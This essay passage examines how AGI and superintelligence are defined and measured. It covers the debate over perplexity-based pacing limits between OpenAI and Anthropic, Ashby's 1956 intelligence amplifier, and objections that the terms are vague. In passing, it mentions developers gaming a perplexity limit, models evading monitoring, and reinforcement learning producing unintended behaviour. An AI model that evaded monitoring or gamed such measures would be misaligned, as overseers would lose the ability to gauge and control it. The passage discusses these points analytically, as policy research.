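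Marketing a product as "superintelligence" doesn't change the meaning of a statute that defines the term. It matters more where a contract or policy uses the term without defining it, because a court may turn to ordinary usage. If ordinary usage includes chatbots that help people plan holidays, a promise not to build superintelligence is either already broken or means very little. If a company advertises superintelligence, a prosecutor could also cite the advertisement against the company.

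President Trump's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" makes drafting harder still, because the new phrase covers everything the old one did, including film recommenders. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of ordinary AI closely follows the existing statutory one, and the bill defines artificial superintelligence as "artificial intelligence" with three additional characteristics. An agency that applied the new term to that definition would be defining superintelligence as "Super Intelligence" with those characteristics. The legal categories would remain, because an executive order can't rewrite an act of Congress. But a federal document could then use nearly identical names for a film recommender and a machine that might escape human control.

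### Limits measured in perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that avoids the word. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as a measure.

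Suppose a text continues with three particular words. Before seeing each one, two models give the correct word these probabilities:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second word | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third word | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Typical probability (geometric mean) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Loss (natural logarithm of perplexity) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Bits needed to store the three words | 6 | 3 |

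Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability. Model A's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words, and Model B's is the same as in a choice between two. The last row shows why Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability models gave the correct word fragment rose from 37% to 47%. That seems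 a small change for such a large difference in ability.

Perplexity also doesn't measure how far the models exceed people, because it has no human comparison group. A person guessing the next fragment of a program would probably do much worse than GPT-3.5. A loss of 0.76 became interesting only because somebody noticed what models could do at that loss. So although the limit would be exact, developers would still have to choose it by looking at other abilities.

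*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, perplexity is only distantly related to tests that could guide decisions, it misses progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss from which perplexity is calculated cannot fall to zero, and without knowing its minimum, it is hard to tell how much progress a given fall represents. A fall from 0.76 to 0.73 would cover half the remaining distance if the minimum were 0.70, but only a twelfth if it were 0.40.

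Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model skills such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's index of general capability.

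GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would not prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as frontier capability, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

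Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose such a model has a loss of 0.76 on ordinary fragments, but 1% of the test consists of fragments with a Z, and it gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Each fragment with a Z then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.89. That is only slightly better than GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904, so a model at the level OpenAI associates with solving open mathematical problems would score about the same as one from 2024.

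An inspector who looked at the individual predictions would spot that trick, but subtler changes to the training data would be harder to catch. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument for a model's safety, and would accept a limit on it as one part of a larger scheme. A perplexity limit may also be better than a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who argues that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which shows up in perplexity but not in a count of operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold counts operations, so it would miss these gains.

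The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives priority to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models.

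The two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements". They differ more over who does the measuring. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post includes evaluators working inside the laboratories. Without such evaluators, each company would report a score on code that no one else can see, and a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI could correspond to almost any number at Anthropic.

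## The analogy between amplifying force and amplifying thought

Most definitions of superintelligence specify whom a machine must outperform, but not by how much. W. Ross Ashby offered a figure in 1956, writing that if machines amplified thought as well as engines amplify muscle, people who work with their brains could bring an IQ of a million to their problems.

Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes the 25 volumes of notebooks in which Ashby worked out his ideas about the brain between 1928 and his death in 1972. People still compare AI with the steam engine, usually less carefully than Ashby did.

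### From Roman slaves to an IQ of a million

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, begins with the complaint that people have built a civilisation they can't understand. Their first instinct is to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes who can. Ashby thought this hopeless because human intelligence seemed to be as limited as muscle power. Intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and nobody above 200.

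Ashby compares the shortage of intelligence to the Romans' shortage of physical strength. Some Roman engineering called for more strength than people had, and Ashby supposes that the Romans sometimes thought of breeding stronger slaves. That would never have got them far. The real advance came when Watt and others took power from nature instead of from bodies. By the 1950s, a workman whose muscles supplied about a tenth of a horsepower could control a thousand horsepower, or 10,000 times as much. Multiplying an average IQ of 100 by 10,000 gives Ashby's figure of one million. He therefore wanted an intelligence amplifier, a device that, "supplied with a little intelligence, will emit a lot".

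To design an intelligence amplifier, Ashby had to decide what to amplify. He chose selection, which means picking an acceptable answer from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. If each of the equation's 13 symbols could be any of 50 signs, about one string in 2⁷³ would be the right one. Even so, Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads their left and right turns as a code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

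A child who hasn't learned mathematics will write a wrong sum as readily as the right one. Learning mathematics makes the child produce fewer different answers, because it eliminates the wrong ones. Ashby thought people should admire geniuses for how well they discard ideas, rather than for having a lot of them, which anybody can do.

### How a stoker gets round the conservation of energy

Ashby used an analogy with physical power to answer the objection that a machine can't do better than its designer because it can select only what it was built to select. Medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's power, because the levers, cogs and pulleys they knew never put out more work than somebody put in. Yet a stoker can keep every wheel in a factory turning by shoveling coal into a furnace.

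He does it in two stages. First he lifts the coal, which gains no more energy than his muscles supply. Then the coal burns, makes steam and turns the wheels, using energy it already contained. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, and burning it releases about 30 million. The engineers' law holds at each stage. Their mistake would have been to assume that the energy in the first stage limits the energy in the second.

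Ashby illustrates the parallel for selection with someone looking for a plumber. The person knows two, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. Choosing one of two is a one-bit selection, since a bit is one halving of the possibilities. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 names, which is a 15.6-bit selection because log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6. Both selected the same plumber, but from sets of very different sizes, and the one-bit choice set off the 15.6-bit one. Similarly, a gardener who picks a sieve has in effect sorted thousands of stones from the soil, and directors who appoint a personnel manager have in effect chosen the staff.

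The extra selection has to come from somewhere, and here it comes from whoever compiled and alphabetized the directory, just as the factory's energy comes from the coal. The introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers makes a similar point about machines that learn. Such a machine has two designers, the person who built it and the environment that keeps sending it information, so it can be better than the person could have made it directly. The introduction also mentions that a program had just beaten the world backgammon champion. Few people would now defend the objection as Ashby stated it, since AI systems have proved theorems that their builders could not.

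### Letting the machine do the selecting

The secretary is a person, and Ashby wanted a machine that would select by itself. He proposed joining two systems so that neither can come to rest unless the other does. One is the system with the problem, such as an economy. The other is a solver, which comes to rest only when a stated condition holds and otherwise keeps disturbing the first at random. The pair keeps changing until it happens to reach a state that meets the condition, and then it stays there. The designer has to state the condition but doesn't need to know which state will meet it.

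Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the homeostat, out of military surplus parts. Each of its four identical units had a vane dipping into a trough of water, and the vane's position altered the current the unit sent to the others. Haug explains that pushing one vane set all four moving. If they failed to settle in the middle, the machine kept switching its circuits to new random settings until they did. Ashby had given it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which were stable. If one in a hundred was stable, finding a stable one would be a selection of about 6.6 bits.

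Magazines and radio programmes promoted the homeostat as an "artificial brain", but Ashby had a larger problem solver in mind. He gave the example of asking it for a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family.

### The time it takes to search

Ashby spent the rest of the paper on the objection he most expected, that this kind of search would take far too long. He first imagined a chess position with ten men on each side, each able to move to six squares. He put the possibilities at 6¹⁰ for each turn and 6⁴⁰ for two turns by each player. A machine checking a million of these per second would need nearly a billion billion years.

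This is a mistake. Ashby multiplied the pieces' options together, but a chess player moves only one piece at a time, so he should have added them. That gives 60 possible moves each turn and about 13 million sequences of four turns, which the same machine would get through in 13 seconds. His answer to the objection depends on this difference between multiplying and adding options.

In his main example, a solution has 1,000 components, such as the ratio of coal to oil production or the amount to invest in heavy industry, and each component has 100 possible values. A solver that can test only complete solutions may have to try up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. If it can test each component separately, it needs at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 trials. Similarly, opening a combination lock with three dials can take up to 1,000 tries, but 30 are enough if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit.

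Most real problems lie between these extremes because each component affects only some of the others. The table extends Ashby's example to components that come in groups, where the solver must test every combination within a group but can solve each group separately. The faster speed, a million trials per microsecond, is one Ashby himself considered.

| Components the solver must test together | Trials needed | Time at one per second | Time at a million per microsecond |
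|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 28 hours | Almost none |
| 2 | 5 million | 58 days | Almost none |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹² | 63,000 years | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁴ years | 320 years |
| All 1,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | More than 10¹⁹⁹² years | More than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years |

A faster machine makes a great difference in the middle of the table and practically none at the bottom, so the method works only if problems break into fairly small pieces. Ashby believed that social and economic problems often do, though he admitted that nobody had studied this properly. His own examples aren't very encouraging, since the best wage difference between skilled and unskilled workers, for one, surely depends on how much the country invests in heavy industry.

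He had other ways of shortening the search. One is to search a model instead of the real thing, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they worked out Neptune's position on paper. That took them a few months, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Another is to use what people already know about similar problems. In the best case, where every test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, even the 1,000-component problem would take only 6,644 tests, or less than two hours at one per second.

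Continuity has probably been the most important suggestion. If a small change in a setting makes only a small change in the result, a searcher can tell whether it is getting closer to a solution. Developers rely on this when they train neural networks, using calculus to find which direction to adjust billions of numbers at once without having to try all the combinations. Ashby also thought that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving one piece by one square can change the whole game, whereas most of nature is more continuous.

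### Horsepower has a unit, and IQ doesn't

Multiplying horsepower makes sense. The scale has a true zero, so 1,000 horsepower is 10,000 times a tenth of a horsepower. Power also adds up, since ten horses pulling together deliver about ten times as much as one. A single number is enough to describe power because people can convert it from one use to another, as when the same engine pumps water or grinds corn.

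An IQ is a person's rank within a population, converted into a number. On the scale Ashby used, the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so a score of 130 means somebody did better than about 98% of people, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion has an IQ above 200. The absence of such people is therefore mostly a result of how the scale works, and is poor evidence that minds have a natural limit.

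An IQ of a million would be nearly 67,000 standard deviations above average. It would be the highest score in a population whose size would take almost a billion digits to write down, yet it wouldn't indicate what that person could do. IQs also can't be added together, because two people with IQs of 100 are not equivalent to one with an IQ of 200. One mental ability can't be converted into another, either. GPT-5, for example, had ample mathematical ability but couldn't exchange any of it for the lasting memory it lacked.

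Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), but tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine.

Ashby used the million only for effect, though. His argument uses bits, which have a true zero and can be added. But bits measure how far somebody narrowed down the possibilities, not how hard it was to do so (optimization power has a similar problem). The secretary can make a 15.6-bit selection in a minute because the directory is in alphabetical order, while it can take a century to settle whether a famous conjecture is true, which is a one-bit question. Counting the bits in the whole proof doesn't solve this. A proof of 10,000 symbols might come to 56,000 bits, at 5.6 bits per symbol, but somebody who recited a memorised poem of the same length would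 get the same score.

### What plays the part of coal

In Ashby's design, the raw material is random variation, which might come from a noisy vacuum tube, for example, and the driving force is the tendency of systems to settle into equilibrium. Random variation seems more like a very poor ore than a fuel, since it contains a little of everything but is nearly all waste. Twice as much coal does about twice as much work, but doubling the number of random guesses adds at most one bit of selection. A machine that tests a million random possibilities can achieve about 20 bits, and to reach 40 it must test a million million.

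Data is a better counterpart to coal. Coal stores energy that plants took from sunlight long ago, and human writing stores selections people have already made, since writers discard most of their bad sentences before anyone sees them. A language model trained on this writing therefore starts with far better guesses than the random output of a vacuum tube. It also blurs Ashby's distinction between producing possibilities and selecting among them, because it rejects nearly every possible next word as it writes.

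Computation is the other candidate, and its supply is growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what the same hardware can do. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute grows by Ashby's factor of 10,000 in four years.

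This doesn't mean that machines will be 10,000 times as intelligent in four years. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the step before, 10,000 times as much computation produces four steps. If ability grows in proportion to computation, it also increases 10,000 times. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between. Engineers could settle the same question about steam engines by measuring how much work each ton of coal did. Nobody can do this for thought in general, because there is no agreed unit for the output.

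### Whether the user still steers

According to Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, the user of Ashby's device provides a criterion for success and helps build the machine. One part of the machine then generates courses of action, another selects among them, and the process stops when one meets the criterion. The user doesn't need to know what the alternatives were.

A crane driver has more control than the user of an intelligence amplifier. The crane supplies nearly all the force, but the driver decides where the load goes and can watch it on the way. An intelligence amplifier also supplies some of the direction, because it amplifies the ability to choose.

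How much this matters depends on how completely the user's criterion determines the result. In the plumber example it does so fully, since the caller wants Green and gets Green, but Ashby's three conditions for a good society determine very little. A government could probably meet all three by conscripting everybody without a job and locking up anybody who looked violent, and the solver would stop there if it happened to try that first. It would also keep accepting £500 a year long after inflation had made that income hopelessly low. In the simplest version, the solver runs its trials on the real country, so the people there would have to live through every policy that failed.

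The user can rule out bad solutions by adding conditions, but thinking of the right conditions takes intelligence on the user's part. The more of the selecting the machine does, the less of the result the user has chosen, a trade-off that has no equivalent in a steam engine. Often this is fine, since somebody who asks for a proof rarely minds which of several correct proofs they get. It is a problem when the user cares about differences they forgot to mention, as most people would if the result were a whole society. With current AI systems, it is also unclear who "the user" is, because the criterion comes partly from the person typing the request and partly from the company that trained the model.

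### Strength is a bundle of abilities too

Physical strength may be a better comparison than horsepower. Like intelligence, it has no single unit, yet people talk about it without difficulty. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this case in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Someone who says that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping things and so on. One word can stand for all of these abilities because they tend to go together, but it stops being useful in close cases. If Tyson is the better boxer and Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, the question of which man is stronger may have no answer.

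Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. People's verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, which is close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strengths of their two hands. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher mathematical score will also have the higher verbal score about 76% of the time, and the one with the stronger right hand will also have the stronger left hand about 77% of the time.

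This comparison is a little unfair, because two hands are more alike than algebra and reading comprehension. A fairer test would compare different parts of the body. *The Relationships Between Upper and Lower Extremity Muscle Strength*, a study of 30 adults who trained with weights, compared grip with leg strength and also found a correlation of 0.76 on people's dominant side. But the correlation between grip and legs was only 0.37 for how quickly people built up force, and −0.48 for endurance, so people whose grip lasted longer tended to have legs that tired sooner. *Factors associated with muscle strength in 10–16-year-old trained male children and adolescents* reviews research in which healthy women's grip strength correlated at only about 0.5 with back strength and with thigh strength.

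These results support Alexander's argument more than they weaken it. The abilities grouped under "strength" are less closely related than his example suggests, and the word doesn't cover endurance, yet nobody proposes to give it up.

Alexander also argues that the correlations hold for machines, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both halves of the SAT. Later evidence supports this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two studies in which models' scores on different tests had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Krakauer found an average of 0.82 across eight tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten tests.

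But that last paper treats the result partly as a fault in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Correlations also drop when the tests have less in common. Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although both sets of scores came from only a few models. And an average across many models partly reflects that newer ones are better at nearly everything.

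Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-2 is therefore much like comparing Tyson with the grandmother, and it is reasonable to call GPT-4 more intelligent. But definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, which is more like comparing Tyson with a forklift truck. The forklift can lift two tonnes but can't wrestle or open a jar. Lifting and gripping go together in people because the same body does both, but they needn't go together in a forklift. People buying a forklift ask how much it can lift and how high, rather than how strong it is overall.

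Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a machine with such a jagged profile a "strange intelligence". They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of task is enough to show whether a machine has general intelligence. This seems right for now. If a machine ever beat people at almost everything, the comparison would be as easy as the one between Tyson and the grandmother, because any reasonable way of weighing its abilities would give the same answer.

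### Whether the "super" is in the equipment

Another objection is that machines may become enormously capable without becoming more intelligent. Bernard Jennings thinks the word "superintelligence" rests on a category error, because researchers use it to describe faster processing, better hardware and greater scale. He would call a system with these advantages "super-equipped". In his view, it has more to think with but thinks in the same way as before, much as a crane does the same thing as a person lifting a box.

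Jennings bases this on a theory in which intelligence resolves conflicts in exactly eight ways, derived from three types of constraint and four mechanisms for dealing with them. On this theory, more computing power couldn't make a system more intelligent if it already used all eight as well as possible. Three types and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so the argument depends heavily on the reasons for having only eight.

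Even if the number is right, the ceiling may not limit anything that people care about. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of a single kind of logic gate, so in this sense a pocket calculator and a supercomputer have the same basic operation, but nobody would expect the calculator to forecast the weather. Jennings could reply that this is a difference in equipment, but then "equipment" covers much of what psychologists mean by intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list larger working memory and faster internal processing among the advantages that digital minds gain from more computing power. If a woman's working memory doubled, she would do better on intelligence tests, and nobody would attribute the improvement to better equipment.

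The distinction is easier to see in people, whose tools have improved enormously while their brains have barely changed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) calls the ability to solve problems with such tools "techne" and distinguishes it from intelligence. Ashby's workman has far more techne than a Roman, though his arms are no stronger.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, goes further and treats the brain as one tool among many. In Vinding's argument, humans gained their advantage over lions through upright walking, vocal cords and nimble hands, as well as a brain that can absorb culture. A clever head on a body without limbs could think of useful things but couldn't make them. On this view, superhuman mental tools are already common, and engineers at Intel couldn't design a new chip without computers that do calculations no person could. Vinding compares intelligence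 to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on many different things.

If the brain is a tool, though, it is an unusual one, because it chooses and invents the others. A lion would gain nothing from a rifle. Vinding replies that suitable tools, such as powerful armour, might well have let lions kill many people. That may be true, but someone else would have had to design the armour.

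Jennings also has a practical worry, that talk of superintelligence leads people to prepare for minds they could never understand, when they should expect familiar kinds of malfunction at electronic speed and on the scale of a civilisation. That advice is sensible whether or not there are eight ways of thinking, and it applies to Ashby's solver, which could ruin a country without understanding anything. Ashby wouldn't have minded the objection that all the power was in the equipment. Near the start of his paper, he set aside the "real" nature of intelligence because he wanted to solve problems.

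### Cheap thought as an industrial product

Genewein and colleagues revive the comparison with the industrial revolution in a form that avoids most of the problems with units. They call it "cognitive industrialization" when the mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap, standardised commodity sold by several interchangeable suppliers. This doesn't require AI to become more intelligent than it is now.

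If effective compute keeps growing tenfold each year, then in ten years people could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today, which is more than one for every human being. Genewein and colleagues also consider a more cautious case in which spending stops growing and only hardware and algorithms improve. The computing cost of a fixed task then falls each year to about a quarter of the previous year's level. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and slightly less than $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given test score has fallen faster than this, by a factor of five to ten a year in one study and 13 in another, partly because suppliers compete.

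Costs have a unit and a true zero, so Ashby's ratio makes sense for them. If costs fell fourfold each year, a given piece of mental work would become 10,000 times cheaper in six to seven years. People could then afford much more thinking, but this implies nothing about whether the machines could think of anything new. In many of their examples, Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anybody could spend a few dollars to launch a research project that only a few organisations can pay for now, such as finding and patching hundreds of security flaws.

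They mention several possible obstacles. The most useful models may need much more computation than today's, which would cancel some of the savings. Companies may use their chips for research instead of serving customers. In a contest such as cyber-defence, cheaper attacks force defenders to buy more protection, so both sides may spend as much as before. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, but at these rates that would delay the result by three or four years.

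The history of muscle power suggests a further limit. Ashby's workman, supplying a tenth of a horsepower for eight hours, does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work. An American household can buy that much electricity for roughly ten cents. People still earn a living by moving furniture because the job also takes grip, balance and the ability to judge whether a sofa will fit round a corner. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that many mental tasks may still need a person, at least for a while. Those tasks would delay the rest of the work, which would give companies a strong reason to automate them next.

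## The objection that the terms are too vague

A claim that AGI has arrived depends on what the term means, whereas the cost of a piece of mental work can fall ten-thousandfold whether or not anyone agrees on what intelligence is. Many people think the term no longer means enough to be useful, for any of four reasons. Some say it has no sharp boundary, and others that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank minds by it. A more mathematical objection is that a system can be general only relative to some set of tasks. The fourth is that people stretch the definition to suit themselves.

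### A cloud seen from inside

Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She doesn't object to fuzziness itself, since love and justice are fuzzy too. When AI systems could only read postcodes or filter spam, they were so far outside the cloud that everyone who used the term had roughly the same direction in mind. AI has since improved unevenly, and today's best systems meet some definitions while falling well short of others. Had it improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, systems would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Now one person discussing AGI can mean a 2025 chatbot with tools, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without us and a third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

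Claims made in the past few years support her point. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, disagreed in the same article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than humans do while reading far less.

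At Astra's launch in September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. He was more definite in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, reports that Brockman expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. Days later Huang declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. Marcus didn't think Astra had shown AGI. He said that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks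 he had chosen with Brundage.

The most careful case that AGI has already arrived is a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. Their starting definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

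Johnson, writing for the university, describes the San Diego researchers' three tiers of evidence. A system on the lowest tier can hold an adequate conversation. On the middle tier it wins olympiad gold medals and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and on the highest it makes revolutionary discoveries. The researchers put the leading models of early 2026 on the middle tier, and observe that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Johnson also mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

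Readers of Daily Nous objected mostly to what the comment left out. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations, whereas the San Diego researchers compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Daniel Story noticed that they define AGI by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour is never enough to show intelligence, since a huge lookup table like Ned Block's could produce it. When a person answers a question, Maudlin counts the fact that they used an ordinary brain as part of the evidence. Similarly, a shopper can trust a quick look at an apple until somebody makes convincing fakes.

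Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, adds that we can't explain people's behaviour without appealing to intelligence, but we can fully explain what language models do by saying that they statistically predict the next word. That explanation seems incomplete. Knowing that a model predicts words doesn't explain how it proved a theorem, any more than knowing that neurons fire explains how a mathematician did. Bergen says that researchers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded. Even a complete explanation wouldn't seem to rule out intelligence, since people would presumably still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

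The San Diego researchers admit that there is no "bright line" for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They reply that we can recognise clear cases without one, since we can tell that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. That is a good answer to the complaint about boundaries. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we can still tell whether most men are bald.

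It doesn't help much with Astra, though, which isn't a clear case. And the argument over the *Nature* comment wasn't mainly about a boundary. Conner, Story and Maudlin could agree with the comment about every test score and still disagree with it about AGI, because they mean something different by the term. The term is ambiguous as well as vague, and ambiguity is easier to fix, since a speaker can say which meaning they intend.

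### Whether minds can be ranked

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence isn't a single dimension. A clearer definition would therefore not satisfy him. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly also thinks that every mind involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

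Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that mental abilities can work against each other. For example, young children's minds are changing so fast that they learn quickly and flexibly, but this also makes them bad at long-term planning.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call AI "strange intelligence", make a similar argument against the idea that AI moves along a line from narrow to general to superintelligent. To place a system on the line, somebody has to list the kinds of task, weight them and combine the results into one number. One reasonable method might give a system 3.56, and another might give it a very different score. Human-level intelligence is also an odd point to mark on the line, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody uses them as the standard.

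Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant" systems because their abilities are so uneven. A developer would have to dumb such a system down to make it resemble a normal adult. AI could therefore become extremely powerful without passing through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning might miss what was happening. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to keep some weaknesses that people don't have, so they doubt that a superintelligence in the full sense is likely.

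These arguments count against ranking every mind, but two minds can still be ranked if one is better on every dimension, as Tyson and the grandmother can be ranked for strength. If two systems have ten unrelated abilities, the probability that one beats the other at all ten is only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512, so we should expect that Kelly's animals can't be ranked in a single order. But a machine that beat every person at every task would rank above us however the tasks were weighted.

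Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do. That prediction could turn out wrong, so the idea of such a machine can't be meaningless. His argument about trade-offs also uses the wrong comparison, because a superintelligence only has to beat humans. A program that plays both chess and Go may lose to the best specialized chess program and still beat every human at both games. Gopnik's trade-off applies to a single growing brain, but a machine could have one part that learned quickly and another that planned.

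However, this reply works only for definitions that say "every task". Most definitions say "most" or "nearly all", and for those the weights matter again. Suppose a machine beats everyone at 95 tasks on a list of 100. Someone who thinks the other five deserve more attention could divide each into ten, and the machine would then win at 95 tasks out of 145, or 66%. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that some weaknesses will persist, people will probably keep arguing about such lists for a long time.

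### General at which tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the statement "this system is AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory, time and tools. The system must then meet nine requirements. It must succeed at a large enough share of the tasks, adapt to new ones, carry over what it learns, combine its skills and cope with small disturbances. It must also work from high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

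Majumdar's main theorem is that the same system can qualify under one task distribution and fail under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The conclusion is surely right, but nobody would test generality with a single task. The gap in early 2026 between AI's results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index is more persuasive evidence.

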